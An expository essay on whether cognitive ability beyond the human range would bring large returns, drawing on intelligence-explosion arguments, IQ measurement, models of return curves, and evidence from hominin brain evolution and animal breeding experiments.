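# Returns to cognitive ability beyond the human range, and what differences among people can show about them

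## What a return to cognitive ability is and why its shape is disputed

The return to cognitive ability is the change in some outcome, such as earnings, scientific discoveries or surviving offspring, that comes with a given increase in ability. Cognitive ability here means how well a person or a system reasons, learns and solves problems across many tasks. Psychologists and economists estimate these returns by following people with different test scores and comparing their outcomes. Biologists study how larger brains benefited human ancestors, who needed more food to support them. Neither body of work covers ability above the human range, and people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the returns there.

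The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for large returns beyond the human range in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

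That conclusion assumes something about returns, namely that each improvement in the designer yields a large enough improvement in the thing designed. Otherwise the process slows to a stop. The assumption now matters in practice because AI companies already use their systems in the research that produces the next ones, as Toby Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The "effective compute" behind those systems is also growing about tenfold each year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper gets this figure by multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then rounding down. The value of that increase will depend on returns.

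### Measuring cognitive ability

Psychologists estimate a person's ability from tests of skills such as vocabulary, memory, speed and abstract reasoning. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, even when the skills look different. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and John Carroll later found it in all of the more than 400 twentieth-century studies he re-analysed. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe it as a hierarchy, with single tests at the bottom, domains such as memory or processing speed above them, and a general factor called g at the top. When people of widely differing ability take a varied set of tests, g accounts for about 40% of the differences in their scores. The rest comes from strengths in particular domains, skill at particular tests, and error.

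Two quite different sets of tests rank people on g in nearly the same order, and the ranking lasts, with scores at age 11 correlating at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. The cause of g is unknown. Most psychologists treat it as a real attribute that makes people better at many tests at once. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* also sets out the alternative view that g is a consequence of test performance, which summarises what people can do but doesn't explain why they can do it. If g only summarises many separate skills, there may be no single quantity that a machine could have much more of.

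IQ is a way of reporting such scores relative to a reference group. In a common procedure, illustrated with a simulated population in *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples*, the test-maker ranks raw scores within an age group and then converts each rank to a position on a bell curve. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. Someone who outscores about 84% of their age group is one SD above the mean and gets 115; outscoring about 98% gives 130. Some test-makers rescale raw scores without forcing them into a bell curve, as the reporting guidelines in *The GRoNC* explain, but the score still shows where a person stands within a reference group. In *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) therefore regard IQ as ordinal at best, meaning that it puts people in order but equal gaps in points need not be equal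 gaps in ability. This becomes a serious problem for anyone who extends the scale past the human range.

The SD is nonetheless a convenient unit for stating returns among people. Deary and colleagues report that an advantage of one SD in youth is associated with a 20–25% lower risk of illness and death over the following decades. Expressed as a correlation with mortality, the same relation is only about 0.15 to 0.2, so ability leaves most of the variation in when people die unexplained. Neither figure is enough to show that raising someone's ability would lengthen their life, since coming from a healthy or well-off family may lead to both high scores and a long life.

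Ability also needs a definition that does not already include the outcome. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel recalls proposing that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the objection and adds that, by the same definition, nobody in history was more intelligent than Stalin. Under such a definition, powerful people count as intelligent simply because they are powerful. The Legg–Hutter score, a measure that Genewein and colleagues borrow for machines, has a milder version of this problem. It is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. A higher score therefore means better average results by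 definition, and whether greater ability improves results can be investigated only for a particular outcome, such as curing a particular cancer.

### Two links between resources and results

A claim about returns can be about how much a mind's ability improves with more resources, such as brain tissue, computing power or training, or about how much more the mind earns, discovers or wins as its ability improves. If R is resources, A is ability and Y is the outcome, then A = f(R) and Y = h(A). For a small increase in R, the gain in Y per unit of R is the product of the two slopes, h′(A) × f′(R).

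The two links can curve in opposite directions. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds one unit of ability, and that each unit of ability doubles the number of research problems a system can solve. Ability then shows steeply diminishing returns to computing power, but problems solved show increasing returns to ability. The two effects cancel, so doubling the computing power doubles the number of problems solved. Someone who had studied only one link would misjudge the overall return, either dismissing further investment as nearly useless because of the first link or expecting explosive growth because of the second.

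Genewein and colleagues mainly discuss the first link. If equal steps in capability require exponentially more effective compute, then exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If capability instead rises in proportion to compute, it also grows exponentially. They think either could be true, or anything in between. Distinguishing this link from the usefulness of extra ability matters as much in biology, because a brain can stop growing when more tissue would take too many resources, even if extra ability would still have been useful.

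### The shapes a return can take

The figures below are invented. They give the value of some outcome at six levels of ability, under five assumptions.

| Ability | Linear | Concave | Convex | Threshold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 34 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 44 | 8 | 30 | 47 |
| 4 | 40 | 51 | 16 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 56 | 32 | 30 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 59 | 64 | 30 | 50 |

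In the linear column, every unit of ability adds 10. In the concave column, each unit adds less than the one before (14, then 10, then 7), which economists call diminishing returns. In the convex column, each unit adds more than the one before, so returns increase. Total gains can keep growing without limit even when returns diminish. A logarithm, for example, rises ever more slowly but eventually passes every finite value. The total gain from a concave curve therefore depends on how many more units of ability can be added and what resources that takes.

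A threshold and a ceiling both look flat on a graph, but for different reasons. Above a threshold, better results are still possible, but people reach them through persistence, money or luck, and more ability makes no difference. At a ceiling, the task allows no better result. For example, even a very clever player of noughts and crosses can do no better than draw against a flawless opponent.

Either link can have a ceiling. Ord lists several that would limit how able a machine becomes, including an optimal silicon chip, an optimal neural network and missing training data. Other limits would apply even to a perfect reasoner, who would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, could still lose a game with a lopsided starting position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect superintelligence to be neither omniscient nor omnipotent,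 though they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence.

The same improvement can show differently shaped returns depending on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On the usual scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Similarly, a system that improves from 90% to 99% to 99.9% correct gains nine percentage points and then 0.9, which looks like sharply diminishing returns, but its average run between mistakes grows from 10 tasks to 100 to 1,000. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the job consists of single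 answers or of long chains in which one error ruins the result.

The shape of returns matters most in a feedback loop like Good's, where the output of one round is the input to the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the loop to a pile of uranium in which each neutron sets off, on average, k more. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the case he called a "fizzle", an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that to w raises the next return to 6.915, after which almost nothing changes. If k is barely above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and if k is well above 1, Good's explosion follows.

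Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published a sceptical calculation of the same kind. If machine design has the diminishing returns familiar from chess, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then by time T it reaches roughly T log T, which is hardly faster than linear growth. Ord discusses the form economists favour, in which ability A grows at the rate kA^r (k is now just a constant). When r = 1, growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, though something would presumably stop the real process long before then. When r = ½, returns diminish, but ability still rises with the square of time. "Diminishing returns" can therefore describe anything from progress that peters out to rapid progress, so the term is of little use without a figure for how quickly returns diminish.

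### Absolute and relative payoffs

Some returns to cognitive ability are absolute, meaning they don't depend on how able other people are. A drug that cures a disease cures it whether or not the chemist had cleverer rivals, and if every chemist became more able, more diseases would have cures. In contests such as elections, lawsuits and chess tournaments, the return comes from being better than the opposition, so if everyone improved equally, nobody's chances would change.

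When payoffs depend on performance relative to an opponent, the same contest can offer increasing returns to the weaker side and diminishing returns to the stronger. In the chess model, leaving draws aside, a player as strong as the opponent wins half the time. Successive doublings of the player's strength raise that to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%, so each doubling adds less than the one before. For a player who starts at one-sixteenth of the opponent's strength, each doubling adds more than the one before, raising the win rate from 6% to 11%, 20%, 33% and 50%.

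A small edge can also decide a contest made up of many decisions. In *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong asked whether missing information might leave a vastly more intelligent machine with a 48% chance of success where a human has 45%. Over a thousand independent decisions, that would mean about 480 successes against 450. If the prize goes to whoever has more successes, the machine would win roughly nine times in ten. The edge stays small if one early failure is fatal or only a handful of decisions count.

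The person who produces an absolute gain may not receive it. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. A study of inventors' incomes would put the return to Trevithick's ability near zero.

### The two inferences in dispute

Sceptics argue from the human record that intelligence beyond the present human level would add little. Natural selection raised the ability of human ancestors over millions of years and then, they argue, stopped near the present level, as it would if the benefits of further ability no longer outweighed its drawbacks. Clever people today are also not especially powerful. Patel remarks that physicists do not run the world, and the AI researcher François Chollet has made a similar argument. *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, an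 essay on whether a runaway AI could defeat the Chinese government, identifies the assumption that returns to intelligence do not diminish seriously as the biggest problem with predictions of AI catastrophe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a reason why returns might diminish. Extra computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding or chess, but in much of the real world a lack of reliable information limits performance before a lack of reasoning does. Patel himself does not draw the sceptical conclusion, since he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means.

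The confident inference starts from how alike human brains are. Imperceptible steps in design connect the least able person to the most able, yet what the two can achieve in physics or mathematics differs enormously. If such a small difference in the brain makes such a large difference in results, a mind that differed from ours far more should achieve far more. Yudkowsky adds an argument for the same conclusion from the pace of human evolution. AI Impacts, in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that AI must therefore cross the human range almost instantly, because similarity between two brains implies very little about how hard it is to engineer the step from one to the other. That objection concerns the link from resources to ability, and leaves open whether a machine well past the human range would gain much by it. On that question,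 both inferences face the same obstacle, which the invented table illustrates on a small scale, where the linear and threshold columns are identical over the first three levels of ability.

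## What the growth of the human brain implies about returns

Brain tissue needs a great deal of energy. Yudkowsky argues that the brains of human ancestors therefore could not have kept growing for millions of years if extra thinking had quickly stopped improving fitness. In biology, fitness means the expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Sceptics draw the opposite lesson from the fact that human brains later stopped growing.

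### The energy budget and the Jevons paradox

An animal can spend energy on its brain, its immune system or any other part of its body. If an extra unit of energy would add more fitness in the immune system than in the brain, animals that moved some energy from brain to immune system would leave more offspring, and the change would spread. As energy shifts, an extra unit becomes less valuable in the immune system and more valuable in the brain, and the shift ends when it would add the same fitness in both. In a species near this equilibrium, the last unit of energy spent on each part of the body brings roughly the same return.

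The human brain takes roughly 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets a smaller brain do the same thinking for 19%. If people already outwit deer as well as they need to, the brain shrinks and the energy goes elsewhere. The brain also shrinks if some part of it scales so badly that more tissue would add little thinking. But if more thinking would still bring large benefits, the mutation makes extra brain tissue more useful for the energy it takes, and the brain grows. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can raise total spending on light because people buy so much more of it.

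Human brains have grown to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky concludes that better brain designs raised the fitness return to brain tissue, and that neither the usefulness of thinking nor the thinking gained from more tissue declined sharply as brains grew. He adds in *New report*, a post announcing the paper, that this growth is not direct evidence of how much intelligence extra tissue adds. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work, because selection can change an organ's size quickly and would have needed far less time if size alone made the difference.

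Whether a more efficient brain evolves to use more energy or less depends on how fast the returns to thinking diminish. Let E be the energy spent on the brain and a the amount of thinking per unit of energy, so total thinking is aE. Suppose an extra unit of thinking adds fitness of c(aE)^(−η), where c is a constant and a larger η means returns diminish faster. Suppose also that a unit of energy adds fitness λ elsewhere in the body. At equilibrium, an extra unit of energy adds the same fitness in either use, so a × c(aE)^(−η) = λ, which makes E proportional to a^((1−η)/η). If η is 2, doubling the brain's efficiency cuts its energy use by about 29%. If η is 1, energy use stays the same, and if η is ½, it doubles.

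If better design drove the growth, η was therefore below 1. Returns still diminish at any η between 0 and 1, so brain growth is no evidence that each unit of thinking was worth more than the last. We also can't infer η from the amount of growth. A fourfold expansion would follow from a fourfold gain in efficiency if η were 0.5, or from a 256-fold gain if η were 0.8. Yudkowsky agrees that the fossil record provides very little evidence about the size of the returns.

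His conclusion also holds only if better design caused the growth. Brains would grow without any gain in efficiency if food became easier to get, which lowers λ, or if a harsher environment made thinking more valuable, which raises c. If η is 2, a sixteenfold rise in the value of thinking relative to energy would quadruple the brain. Returns could therefore have been diminishing steeply throughout.

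González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, modelled this kind of change in the environment. Simulated females divide their energy among the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The model uses measurements of the energy needed to maintain the brain. A larger brain supports more skill, and skill brings in more energy. Brains in the model start near the size of those of australopiths, small-brained human relatives that walked upright, and reach about 1.3 kg, close to the average for women today. This happens when individuals often have to find food or solve other hard problems alone, and when the returns to learning diminish weakly. When those returns diminish strongly, the model produces smaller brains like those of earlier species.

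That result supports the milder form of Yudkowsky's conclusion, in which returns diminish slowly. It is weaker evidence about abilities beyond the human range, because the model's equations limit the share of available energy that an individual can extract to a maximum of 1. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) also explains that the modellers adjusted some parameters by hand, including those for returns to learning, until simulated growth roughly matched human growth. The simulated Neanderthals reach their final brain size much earlier than the fossils indicate.

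In the same model, selection acts only on fertility, never directly on brain size, which seems to contradict Yudkowsky. Fertility depends on the number of mature ovarian follicles, and brains grow because the genetic changes that enlarge them also raise the number of follicles later in life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a possible by-product of selection for something else. But skill still helps indirectly in the model, because a skilled individual obtains more energy, which supports later fertility.

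### How small each improvement could have been

Yudkowsky's second argument is about how much natural selection each improvement required. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, a later species with a larger brain, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If improvements had been getting much harder, he argues, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He accepts that these species are arbitrary markers and relies more on a graph of brain size over time, which looks straight or bends slightly upward.

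Stronger selection, rather than easier improvements, could explain the upward bend. As human ancestors did more with their brains, competition among them probably depended more on cleverness, so selection on brains intensified. Stronger selection could in principle also hide falling returns, though Yudkowsky thinks population genetics makes this unlikely.

Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers 1 + s times the average number of offspring. Most such mutations still die out, because their first few carriers may have no children or may not pass them on. In a large population, the chance that one spreads to everyone, which geneticists call fixation, is about 2s. A mutation that does spread to everyone takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane derived the 2s formula. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2s divided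 by the variance in the number of offspring, so the chance is lower when that number varies more by chance. Simulations of a population of 250,000 in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* closely match 2s when s is small.

The table applies these formulas to a population of 500,000. The last column uses a more exact expression for the time, 2(ln(2Ns) + 0.58)/s, which follows from the appendix to *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations*.

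| Advantage s | Chance of fixation | Generations, 2 ln(N)/s | Generations, more exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6% | 875 | about 730 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | about 26,000 | about 15,000 |

At 25 years per generation, the simpler formula gives about 22,000 years for the stronger mutation and 656,000 for the weaker one. The weaker one must also arise about 500 times, on average, for each time it spreads, compared with about 17 times for the stronger one. When it does spread, it adds only one-thirtieth as much fitness. If both kinds arise equally often, the weaker kind therefore improves fitness about 900 times more slowly.

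This sets a practical minimum on the fitness return per step. If improvements to the brain had brought only negligible advantages, few of them would have spread in the time available. Some geneticists have proposed that the rate of genetic change has risen a hundredfold since the start of farming. Yudkowsky argues that even with such a rise, the return per mutation could not have fallen far. Selection could have been much stronger than the fossils suggest, but then the total improvement in human thinking should also have been very large.

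The lower bound is less certain when a trait depends on many genes, as intelligence does. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* shows how the average of such a trait can move through small changes in the frequency of many variants already in the population, without any of them first reaching fixation. In *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response*, the gap between the population's average and a new optimum shrinks each generation by a fraction V_A/V_S, where V_A is the trait's genetic variance and V_S is larger when selection is weaker. If that fraction were 1%, half the gap would close in about 69 generations, even though no single variant had much effect on fitness.

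A higher average must still raise fitness, or selection would not move it. Yudkowsky's point therefore holds for the trait as a whole, though his formulas no longer set a minimum for each genetic change. Variants with large effects may also matter more when the optimum moves further. In a simulation described in *The “New Synthesis”*, the optimum moved by about 12 genetic standard deviations, and these variants quickly came to account for more of the response.

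He also takes the dominance of a single species by intelligence as a sign that returns did not fall sharply. If each advance had been much harder than the one before, slower species should nearly have caught up, and chimpanzees might have had a simple language by the time humans had full grammar. By contrast, many species are poisonous, and none has driven out the others by having far better poison. But human ancestors did have close competitors. Neanderthal brains were as large as ours, and once the last close competitors had died out, the world would look the same today whether returns had diminished or not. A one-time gain from language and shared knowledge could also have given one species a long lead without making its brain any easier to improve.

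### When small advantages win large prizes

The formulas limit how far the fitness gain from each improvement can fall, but not how far the gain in thinking can fall. Competition for mates can make a small gain in thinking bring a large gain in fitness. If people compete to have children with whoever seems cleverest, someone only slightly cleverer may have many more children. Each generation's improvement in problem-solving could then shrink while selection for problem-solving stayed strong.

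The peacock's tail is the standard example of this kind of competition. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, explain that peahens prefer impressive tails because only healthy males can grow them. The species might do better with a less burdensome signal, but a male that stopped growing a large tail would find no mate. Competition for mates could similarly have enlarged brains beyond the size that helped anyone find food. Bostrom and Sandberg also cite a review of field studies that found that selection through mating success tends to be stronger than selection through survival.

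Yudkowsky accepts the objection in part. The more sexual selection contributed, he says, the more we should lower our estimate of the benefits that would carry over to a machine. A machine trying to work out how proteins fold gets no disproportionate reward for being slightly better than its nearest rival. He still considers sexual selection a strained explanation for the whole record of brain growth, given how much more humans can do than chimpanzees.

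Social rivalry could inflate small advantages in the same way, since a person needs to be only slightly cleverer than a neighbour to outwit them. González-Forero's model gives some evidence against rivalry as the main cause. In the model, conflict sets off an arms race in brain size, but energy costs keep brains from settling at human size. The model cannot test sexual selection because it includes only females, who reproduce without mates. The size of this correction to Yudkowsky's argument remains unknown.

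### Why the growth may have stopped

Evolution stops enlarging the brain when the benefit of a slightly larger one equals the disadvantages, so greater disadvantages alone could have stopped its growth. Bostrom and Sandberg describe two disadvantages that could have increased. Walking upright limits the width of the birth canal, which made large-headed babies dangerous to deliver. The brain also accounts for about 60% of a newborn's energy use, so a larger one would have put more strain on the mother's food supply. Brains could have grown more after birth instead, but that would have required a longer childhood, which was much riskier for foragers than it is today.

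Neanderthals make it harder to attribute the limit on human brain size to the difficulty of birth alone. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give brain volumes of 1,600 to 1,700 cubic centimetres for several late Neanderthals, above the modern average. Yudkowsky adds that many people today have larger heads than average and were born without killing their mothers. He infers that selection for larger brains, as such, was not strong in recent human evolution. The energy large brains need could still have kept brains from growing, since the Neanderthal skulls don't show that foragers elsewhere could have found enough food to support brains that large.

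Yudkowsky goes further in a footnote, conceding it is plausible that returns have levelled off so much that recent gains in efficiency led to brains that use fewer resources overall instead of larger brains. A modest fall in brain size over the last ten thousand years would fit this. If so, η in the algebra above would have risen past 1 at about the level humans reached. He points out that people would not necessarily have become less intelligent, because a more efficient brain can do the same thinking with less tissue.

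Even if returns did level off, the reason may be that extra brain tissue stopped adding much ability, or that extra ability stopped adding many children. The first would matter to someone hoping to make a machine more intelligent by adding hardware, but the second might matter very little. John von Neumann, a mathematician whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they had met, had one child. The return to his ability was low when measured by fitness, but his contributions to mathematics, physics and computing were enormous. Fitness understates the value of thinking in cases like his and overstates it where sexual selection is involved, so an estimate of problem-solving power based on brain size could be too low or too high.

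### Would selection have continued until returns ran out?

The LessWrong post *why do people think intelligence will be easy* gives a sceptical reading. It argues that, because humans dominate almost entirely through their collective intelligence, selection should have favoured more of it until returns diminished. On this view, humans are about as intelligent as was worthwhile, given the limits set by the food supply, the size of the birth canal and the small changes that evolution could make to an existing brain. The post then asks why anyone should be confident that returns start to diminish steeply only far above the human level.

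One reply to the post is that dominance benefits the species, whereas selection mostly depends on the advantage to individuals and their relatives. If a forager's idea brings in 300 extra calories a day for a band of 30 people who share food equally, the forager receives 10 of them. If the brain tissue behind the idea uses 20 calories a day, the forager is worse off, although the band gains 15 times what the tissue uses. Close relatives in the band receive some of the other 290 calories, which reduces this disadvantage but may not remove it. Brain size could therefore settle well below the size that would be best for the group.

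In González-Forero's model, this effect arises because individuals who can solve problems together rely on one another's brains, so selection favours smaller brains. A company that owned a thousand copies of a machine and received everything they produced would not face a similar gap.

The value of ability to one person can also fall as other people acquire it. The economist David Friedman, in *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, compares clever people to tall giraffes. An 18-foot giraffe among 12-foot giraffes has the high leaves to itself, but as more giraffes grow tall, each gets fewer of those leaves, until the extra food only just makes up for the disadvantages of a longer neck. If cleverness works this way, a population can stop evolving greater cleverness even though a cleverer population would produce much more in total. Friedman also suggests that cleverer people may be better at pursuing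 their own happiness at the expense of having children, for example through contraception. He adds that a brain built for very high performance may break down more often, as a racing car does.

Others doubt that humans had reached any equilibrium. Harmful mutations keep appearing and selection removes mild ones slowly, so a population can remain below the level that its environment favours. One commenter on the LessWrong post adds that language, which made intelligence more valuable, may be only 50,000 to 150,000 years old, leaving little time for more efficient brain designs to evolve. AI Impacts contains a related guess, with no measurement behind it, that selection for greater intelligence was never very strong between the first mammals and the first humans. If so, a large gain in ability came from rather little selection, which would point towards high returns to improving a brain.

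The short history of civilisation is also a reason to expect that humans built it before their cognitive ability reached a peak. Writing, cities and science took only about ten thousand years to develop, too little time for brains to evolve very far. The first species able to build a civilisation would therefore do so soon after gaining the ability, and it would be a coincidence if that level of ability were also the highest that selection could reach. A population near the minimum needed for civilisation would look extraordinarily capable beside every other animal, but that comparison alone would not show how much further ability could rise.

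This argument assumes that humans did not have the necessary ability long before they used it. The history of farming raises doubts about that, since many populations began farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago. A more stable climate explains the timing better than the same mental improvement in every population at once. For much of the ice age, which began about 115,000 years ago, people may therefore have already been clever enough to farm. That gap of roughly 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations, was long enough for a mutation with a 3% advantage to spread through the population in the table, but too short for one with a 0.1% advantage. So even if people had the ability that long before they farmed, many mutations with small advantages would not have finished spreading by the time farming began.

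### Why easy improvements have not already evolved

A narrower version of the sceptical reading, which Bostrom and Sandberg call the evolutionary optimality challenge, concerns particular improvements. Anyone who proposes to enhance a human ability should explain why the enhancement has not already evolved. For example, genetic changes that look minor can improve memory in laboratory mice. If better memory has no drawbacks, it is puzzling that it has not spread in nature.

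Increasing a mental trait often has drawbacks, sometimes within the same task. Suppose a forager can collect a fraction 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the berries on a bush in t seconds and needs five seconds to reach the next bush. Leaving after one second yields about 0.075 of a bush's berries per second. Leaving after three yields 0.104, the best possible rate to three decimal places, and staying for ten yields only 0.067. Greater persistence would therefore help a forager who leaves too early and harm one who already leaves at the right time. Stimulant drugs show a similar pattern. They often help people who start with low scores but do little for those who start with high ones, or even worsen their performance.

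Improving one ability can also weaken another. Suppose two abilities compete for the same tissue and each has diminishing returns. At the best division, moving a little tissue from one to the other barely changes overall performance, but moving a lot harms the ability that loses tissue more than it helps the one that gains it. An intervention that improves one test score may therefore lower overall performance. This argument is strongest when the total amount of tissue is fixed, because adding tissue can improve both abilities.

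Bostrom and Sandberg divide the exceptions to their challenge into three groups. The first consists of improvements whose drawbacks were too great for foragers but are manageable now. People in rich countries can easily eat enough to supply a brain that uses more energy, and caesarean sections make larger heads at birth less dangerous. The second consists of improvements that never increased fitness enough to evolve but that people value for other reasons. Greater mathematical ability, for example, might have been a poor use of energy on the savannah and still be worth having. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that anyone proposing an enhancement of this second kind should be able to say what made it bad for fitness, because an unidentified drawback could be a serious medical problem.

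The last group consists of things that evolution could not do or had not yet done. No animal was likely to evolve high-performance silicon chips, however useful they might have been. Natural selection can also get stuck with a design when every small change makes it worse, even if a large redesign would make it better. And many useful changes spread slowly. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to rise from 0.01% of a population to half of it, while one with a 10% advantage takes only 92 generations. If humans lack an improvement, it therefore probably wasn't both simple to evolve and very useful to ancestral foragers, but it could still have offered a small benefit or required a complicated change.

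A machine falls under several of these exceptions, since it can draw power from a grid, has no birth canal to fit through and does not need to leave offspring. Yudkowsky also argues that engineers should find improvements more easily than natural selection did, because they can plan a whole design in advance and make changes that would be useless one at a time. He asks readers to imagine developing car engines if each 2% improvement took a thousand generations to spread and had only a 4% chance of spreading at all. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious. They note that evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still cannot do with the best available technology, so freedom from biological limits does not guarantee that a better design will be easy to find.

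## Measured costs and benefits of intelligence in ancestral conditions

The size of an organ depends on its costs as well as its benefits, so brain size alone cannot show how much cognitive ability benefited human ancestors. Biologists have measured some of the costs, mainly in energy, and have bred animals for larger brains or faster learning to see what the animals gain and lose. There is much less evidence on whether people with greater cognitive ability had more children, and it comes from small-scale societies, ancient DNA, and modern countries where people live very differently from foragers.

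### Energy, childhood and birth

The brain uses 3–4% of resting energy in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. In human adults it uses 20–25%. The share is higher in children, who have large brains and small bodies, and the same review gives 87% for newborns and 44% for five-year-olds. *From fossils to mind*, a newer review, puts the share above 60% at the age when connections between neurons form fastest, and Bostrom and Sandberg gave about 60% for newborns. The estimates disagree, but even the lowest leaves a young child only 56% of its resting energy for everything else.

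An adult needs only a modest amount of extra food to support a larger brain. González-Forero uses a measured figure of 313 megajoules a year for each kilogram of brain, about ten times that for ordinary body tissue. At that rate, a modern brain of 1.3 kg needs about 270 kilocalories a day. A brain of 0.6 kg, roughly the size found in *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, needs about 120. About 25 grams of nuts a day would cover the difference.

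A further small increase in brain size would also have required little extra energy from an adult. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that, across mammals, the brain's energy use rises with its volume raised to the power of about 0.85. A brain 10% larger would therefore need about 8% more energy, or 22 kilocalories a day, which is 1% of the diet of a forager who eats 2,200. If energy use were the only disadvantage of a larger brain, and advantages and disadvantages balanced at the present size, then another 10% of brain would have brought benefits worth only about 1% of a forager's food.

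In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that the gut shrank in human ancestors to offset the energy used by a larger brain. They thought that humans at rest use about as much energy as expected for a mammal of their size, so some other organ must have shrunk to compensate. They proposed the gut because it is small in humans and also uses a lot of energy. A better diet would have made a smaller gut sufficient.

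Later tests gave mixed support to the hypothesis that larger brains evolved alongside smaller guts, which freed energy for the brain. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared 100 species of mammals and found no tendency for larger-brained species to have smaller guts, though they did carry less fat. Pontzer and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, after allowing for body size. That is more than the whole brain needs, so our ancestors may have met the energy needs of larger brains mainly by eating more.

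The body also seems to protect the brain when energy is short. In *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance*, people who had to think and exert themselves at the same time lost proportionally less mental performance than physical performance. This suggests that, at least over a few minutes, a drop in mental ability was more dangerous to our ancestors than a drop in strength.

The brain is a burden to children long before it benefits them. Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020), in *The life history of human foraging*, analysed about 23,000 hunting records from 40 places and found that hunters were most productive between 30 and 35. Many forager children die before that age. If only 60% reached adulthood, a benefit to adults would have to be about 1.7 times as large as a burden on every child just to offset it. The 1% figure for adults therefore underestimates the full burden,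 though nobody knows by how much.

The cost of large brains at birth is harder to quantify. In *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) argue that energy limits brain growth before birth more than the width of the birth canal does, because pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can keep supplying. They calculate that a pelvis about 3 cm wider would let human babies be born with brains as developed as those of newborn chimpanzees, and they doubt that the extra width would make walking much less efficient. If they are right, part of the apparent skeletal limit is another energy cost.

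### Breeding animals for larger brains and faster learning

Most animals learn only moderately well. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons. Selection may not favour better learning, populations may lack the genetic variation to evolve it, or its costs may exceed its benefits. Biologists can test the last two by choosing which animals breed.

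The best-known experiment on brain size used guppies, small tropical fish. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the design. The researchers began with three groups of 75 breeding pairs. They could weigh a guppy's brain only after killing it, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then weighed the parents' brains, adjusted the weights for body length, and bred the next generation from the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains. This produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

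After two generations, guppies bred for large brains had brains 9% bigger relative to body size than guppies bred for small ones, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation the gap was 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%. This rapid change shows that a lack of genetic variation had not kept guppy brains small.

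In the first study, published in 2013, large-brained females were better at learning to find food by the number of symbols displayed. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, as Aiello and Wheeler would predict, and about 19% fewer offspring. They also had advantages that would not show up in offspring counts from a safe tank. Large-brained females survived better when housed with predators, and large-brained males had more developed sexual traits.

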